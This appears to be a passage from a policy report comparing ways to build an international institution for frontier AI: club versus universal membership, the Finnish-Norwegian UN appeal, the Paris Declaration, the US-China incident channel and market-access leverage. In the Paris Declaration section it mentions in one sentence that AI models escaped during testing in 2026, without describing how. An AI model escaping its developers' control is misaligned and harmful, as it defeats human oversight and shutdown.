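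### A small club or everyone

A small group of states that host AI developers, or make the chips they need, can move quickly because few governments have to agree. Its members can also obtain most of the information they need under their own laws. Universal membership gives a say to countries that don't build AI models but use them and suffer from their misuse. It also brings in more information, since an AI-assisted attack could hit a hospital in any country.

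Universal membership would make agreement slower. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given text, ten governments would all accept it about 60% of the time, thirty about 21% of the time, and all 193 UN members about once in 20,000 tries. In practice, governments influence one another and exchange concessions, which improves the odds. The General Assembly can also decide by vote, but a vote does not bind a state that later declines to join a treaty.

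Many institutions have started small and admitted others later. The Financial Action Task Force had 16 founding members and now has about 40. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards through nine regional bodies. Founders keep the advantage of having written the rules. China applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 but entered its successor, the WTO, only in December 2001. During those fifteen years, existing members could demand concessions from China, which had to accept rules that others had made.

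A club can also start with two rival states. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons then won a stronger promise of disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. France and China did not join until 1992. In 1967 the two superpowers already agreed that nobody else should get the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on what they want to prevent in AI, and most of the states they would invite to join already use the technology.

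### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at UN headquarters. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders who signed made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
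- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI models cross certain thresholds of ability.

Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them. Leaders from Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and two Gulf states also signed, but none from Latin America or South Asia did. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that governments had to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call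 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed what appears to be the same appeal.

Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its founding in 1957, whereas a body that grew out of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal would start without the two leading AI powers. It would then find it hard to call states together when a model crossed a threshold, because the first to know would nearly always be an American or Chinese company.

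The appeal does not create an agency or define the thresholds, so UN members would have to negotiate both. António Guterres welcomed the appeal and encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the UN panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A General Assembly resolution setting up a negotiating group would be a firmer sign of progress than more signatures.

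Some of the signatories also joined a declaration outside the UN. On 9 November, nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Five of the states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the earlier text in September. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone had not been among its first signatories. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

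The developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which matters because the models that escaped in 2026 did so during tests rather than after sale. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and to build a public repository for them. Other promises are weaker. Companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration sets no deadlines and provides no staff. Its most unusual feature is that American companies signed an international text without their government. This suggests that a forum could get some facts from companies even if Washington stayed out, although Washington showed in the British case that it can stop them.

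Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a worldwide agreement is the wrong aim because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the United States could instead enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. Only the EU and the United States would need to act, and they could start at once. But existing laws mostly punish harm that has already happened, and the present US administration is unlikely to prosecute the companies whose lead it wants to protect.

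### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US-China dialogue includes the two states with most of the computing power, but so far it commits them only to exchange views and open a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the September summit that produced the dialogue, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz added that nobody had explained what the two sides would tell each other.

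Without a definition of which incidents to report, silence on the channel could mean either that nothing has happened or that the other government does not think an event counts. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union took on a fairly clear duty to notify each other at once of any accident or unauthorised act that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is harder to recognise, since a company may take days to work out that its own model caused a break-in, and the victim may be in a third country.

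Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in remarks reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but also warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing practices would be useful because China has no institute in the international testing network. It would also reveal less than exchanging results, since officials can describe how they test for hacking ability without saying how well any model did.

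The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced very little in writing. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported that, according to the Chinese account, the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, a general aim without details. The White House had not published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) covered the meeting that day.

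The more specific commitment, on military decisions, comes only from what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and he worded it in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts.

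The two countries already have something closer to a permanent forum for trade. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and an agricultural working group is to follow, according to The Straits Times. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the paper that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that it could build trust for harder subjects. That is plausible, but trust can also be lost. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing objected.

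### Who should make the rules

American officials object to any outside authority over American companies and to giving away a lead in AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump told reporters after the September summit that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more. Epoch's estimate is seven months, to which the ChinaTalk writer would add about two months for models that American companies have not yet released.

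These objections rule out a body that could certify or penalise the United States, such as the one Trager proposes, but they may leave room for one that compares test methods and circulates incident reports. Trump himself said in Shenzhen that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", VOA reported.

China presents itself as the defender of wider membership. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi later said the organisation could help make AI a public good for the international community. In Shenzhen he called for China and the United States to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", as paraphrased in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

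The organisation is at an early stage, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in July. China can support broad cooperation while refusing to let foreigners examine model weights, because an organisation can share training, equipment and general principles without inspecting anyone. A Shanghai secretariat could therefore help poorer countries use AI long before it did anything about the safety of Chinese models. The United States is very unlikely to join, and without it the organisation would lack most frontier developers.

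### Using markets as leverage

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that other states act without the United States or China. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their Project Syndicate commentary, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and on independent audits. These governments would also share test facilities and monitor incidents together. They could use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to agree on limits that no developer may cross.

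The EU and the five other countries together produced about $34 trillion in 2025 on IMF estimates, slightly more than the United States, so their combined market is large enough to matter. Output is only a rough guide to spending on AI, however, and the EU accounts for over 60% of the total. The countries would also have to act together. Suppose a company could earn a profit of 20 a year in the whole bloc, and the required tests and audits would cost it 3. It would comply. If South Africa, with a little over 1% of the bloc's output, imposed the same requirements alone, the company would earn only about 0.25 there and would probably leave.

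The EU has already tried part of this. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents if they want to sell in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it. American companies will evidently accept some conditions for access to a market of 450 million people. But these conditions were fairly close to what the more careful companies already did, so they are weaker evidence of how companies would react if told to hold back a model.

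A company can also stay in the bloc but release its models elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that could handle images, because it considered the rules unpredictable. If tests took three months and a company produced a new model every three months, customers in the bloc would always be one model behind. Each member would then be tempted to grant an early exemption to attract business, and other members would have to follow or let their own companies fall behind.

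Market access rules also control sales more directly than development. A company could pass every test for the version it sells while a more capable model escaped from an internal experiment. To prevent this, the bloc would have to make access depend on how a company handles all its models, including those it doesn't sell, much as drug regulators inspect foreign factories before they allow imports. If the US government forbade such inspections, the company would have to choose between obeying it and keeping its customers in the bloc.

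Dependence on American models makes a threat to shut them out less credible. If American companies withdrew, customers could turn to Mistral or to Chinese developers, whose models are about seven months behind on Epoch's measure. That lag would be tolerable for most office work, but a bank defending itself against the newest hacking tools might find it dangerous, and Bessent says attackers are already using some Chinese models. Chinese companies would have to pass the same tests, but many publish their model weights, and customs checks cannot stop people from downloading them. The bloc could end up enforcing its rules strictly against companies that sell access to their models and hardly at all against those that give their models away.

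American retaliation is a serious risk. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. A bloc with 60% of its output in the EU would struggle to keep both countries as members if the United States offered each a separate deal.

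The plan would be safer if members began by requiring the same test reports, accepting one another's audits and publishing the names of companies that refuse to take part. This would be a small burden for companies, and a few American developers have already promised much of it in Paris. Members could still ban sales of the rare model that failed badly, which would be easier to justify to customers at home and to Washington.

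### Three memberships compared

How useful each set of members would be depends on which of the three claims for a permanent forum one cares about most. "Allies only" means the United States and its partners, roughly the members of the testing network.

| | Allies only | United States and China first | Open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper negotiation | Institutes already know one another, but any deal leaves out China | Only two parties, and a deal would cover about 90% of the largest clusters; disputes over trade, chips and Taiwan can interrupt talks | The UN supplies staff and procedures; consensus is slow |
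| More coherent national rules | Best prospects, since members can repeat each other's tests and have regulators in contact | Perhaps common terms for incidents and thresholds, with little effect on laws | Could spread test methods to countries that lack an institute, but with weaker requirements |
| Action without exposing company secrets | Members can see unreleased models if Washington allows it | The most power to restrain developers, and the least willingness to share facts | Suited to incident reports; companies would refuse to send secrets to 193 governments |

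The allied group is the best place for detailed testing, because it could begin next year with people who already work together. Its weakness is that it depends on the United States, as the British institute found when the White House cut off its access. Starting with the United States and China would do the most for safety if it succeeded, but it is the least likely to succeed. The two governments can agree to warn each other long before either would let the other's scientists near its models, because warnings take little trust. A forum open to all could collect incident reports from anywhere, train evaluators and give other countries a reason to regard the rules as their own, but it could not test secret models or restrain the United States and China.

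Membership could differ by task. One secretariat could run an open incident registry, host a smaller testing group and maintain the definitions that the US-China channel needs. States could then take part in the registry without paying for a laboratory, and the United States could join the testing group without accepting a global regulator. The secretariat would need to keep the parts strictly separate and have rules for ending a country's access if relations broke down, as they did between CERN and Russia.

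If the institution starts with an allied group and expands, the main risk is that China will not want to join rules it had no part in writing, and will put its effort into the Shanghai organisation instead. Undecided countries would then have to choose between two sets of tests and two incident registries. Members could lower that risk by fixing an admission rule at the start. For example, any state could join the testing group once its institute had reproduced a reference result to within 5 points, which would take about 770 tasks on each side under the earlier assumptions. China could meet that condition through its own work, without fifteen years of bargaining over entry. The United States would probably ask for a veto, and its allies would have to decide whether US participation was worth granting one.
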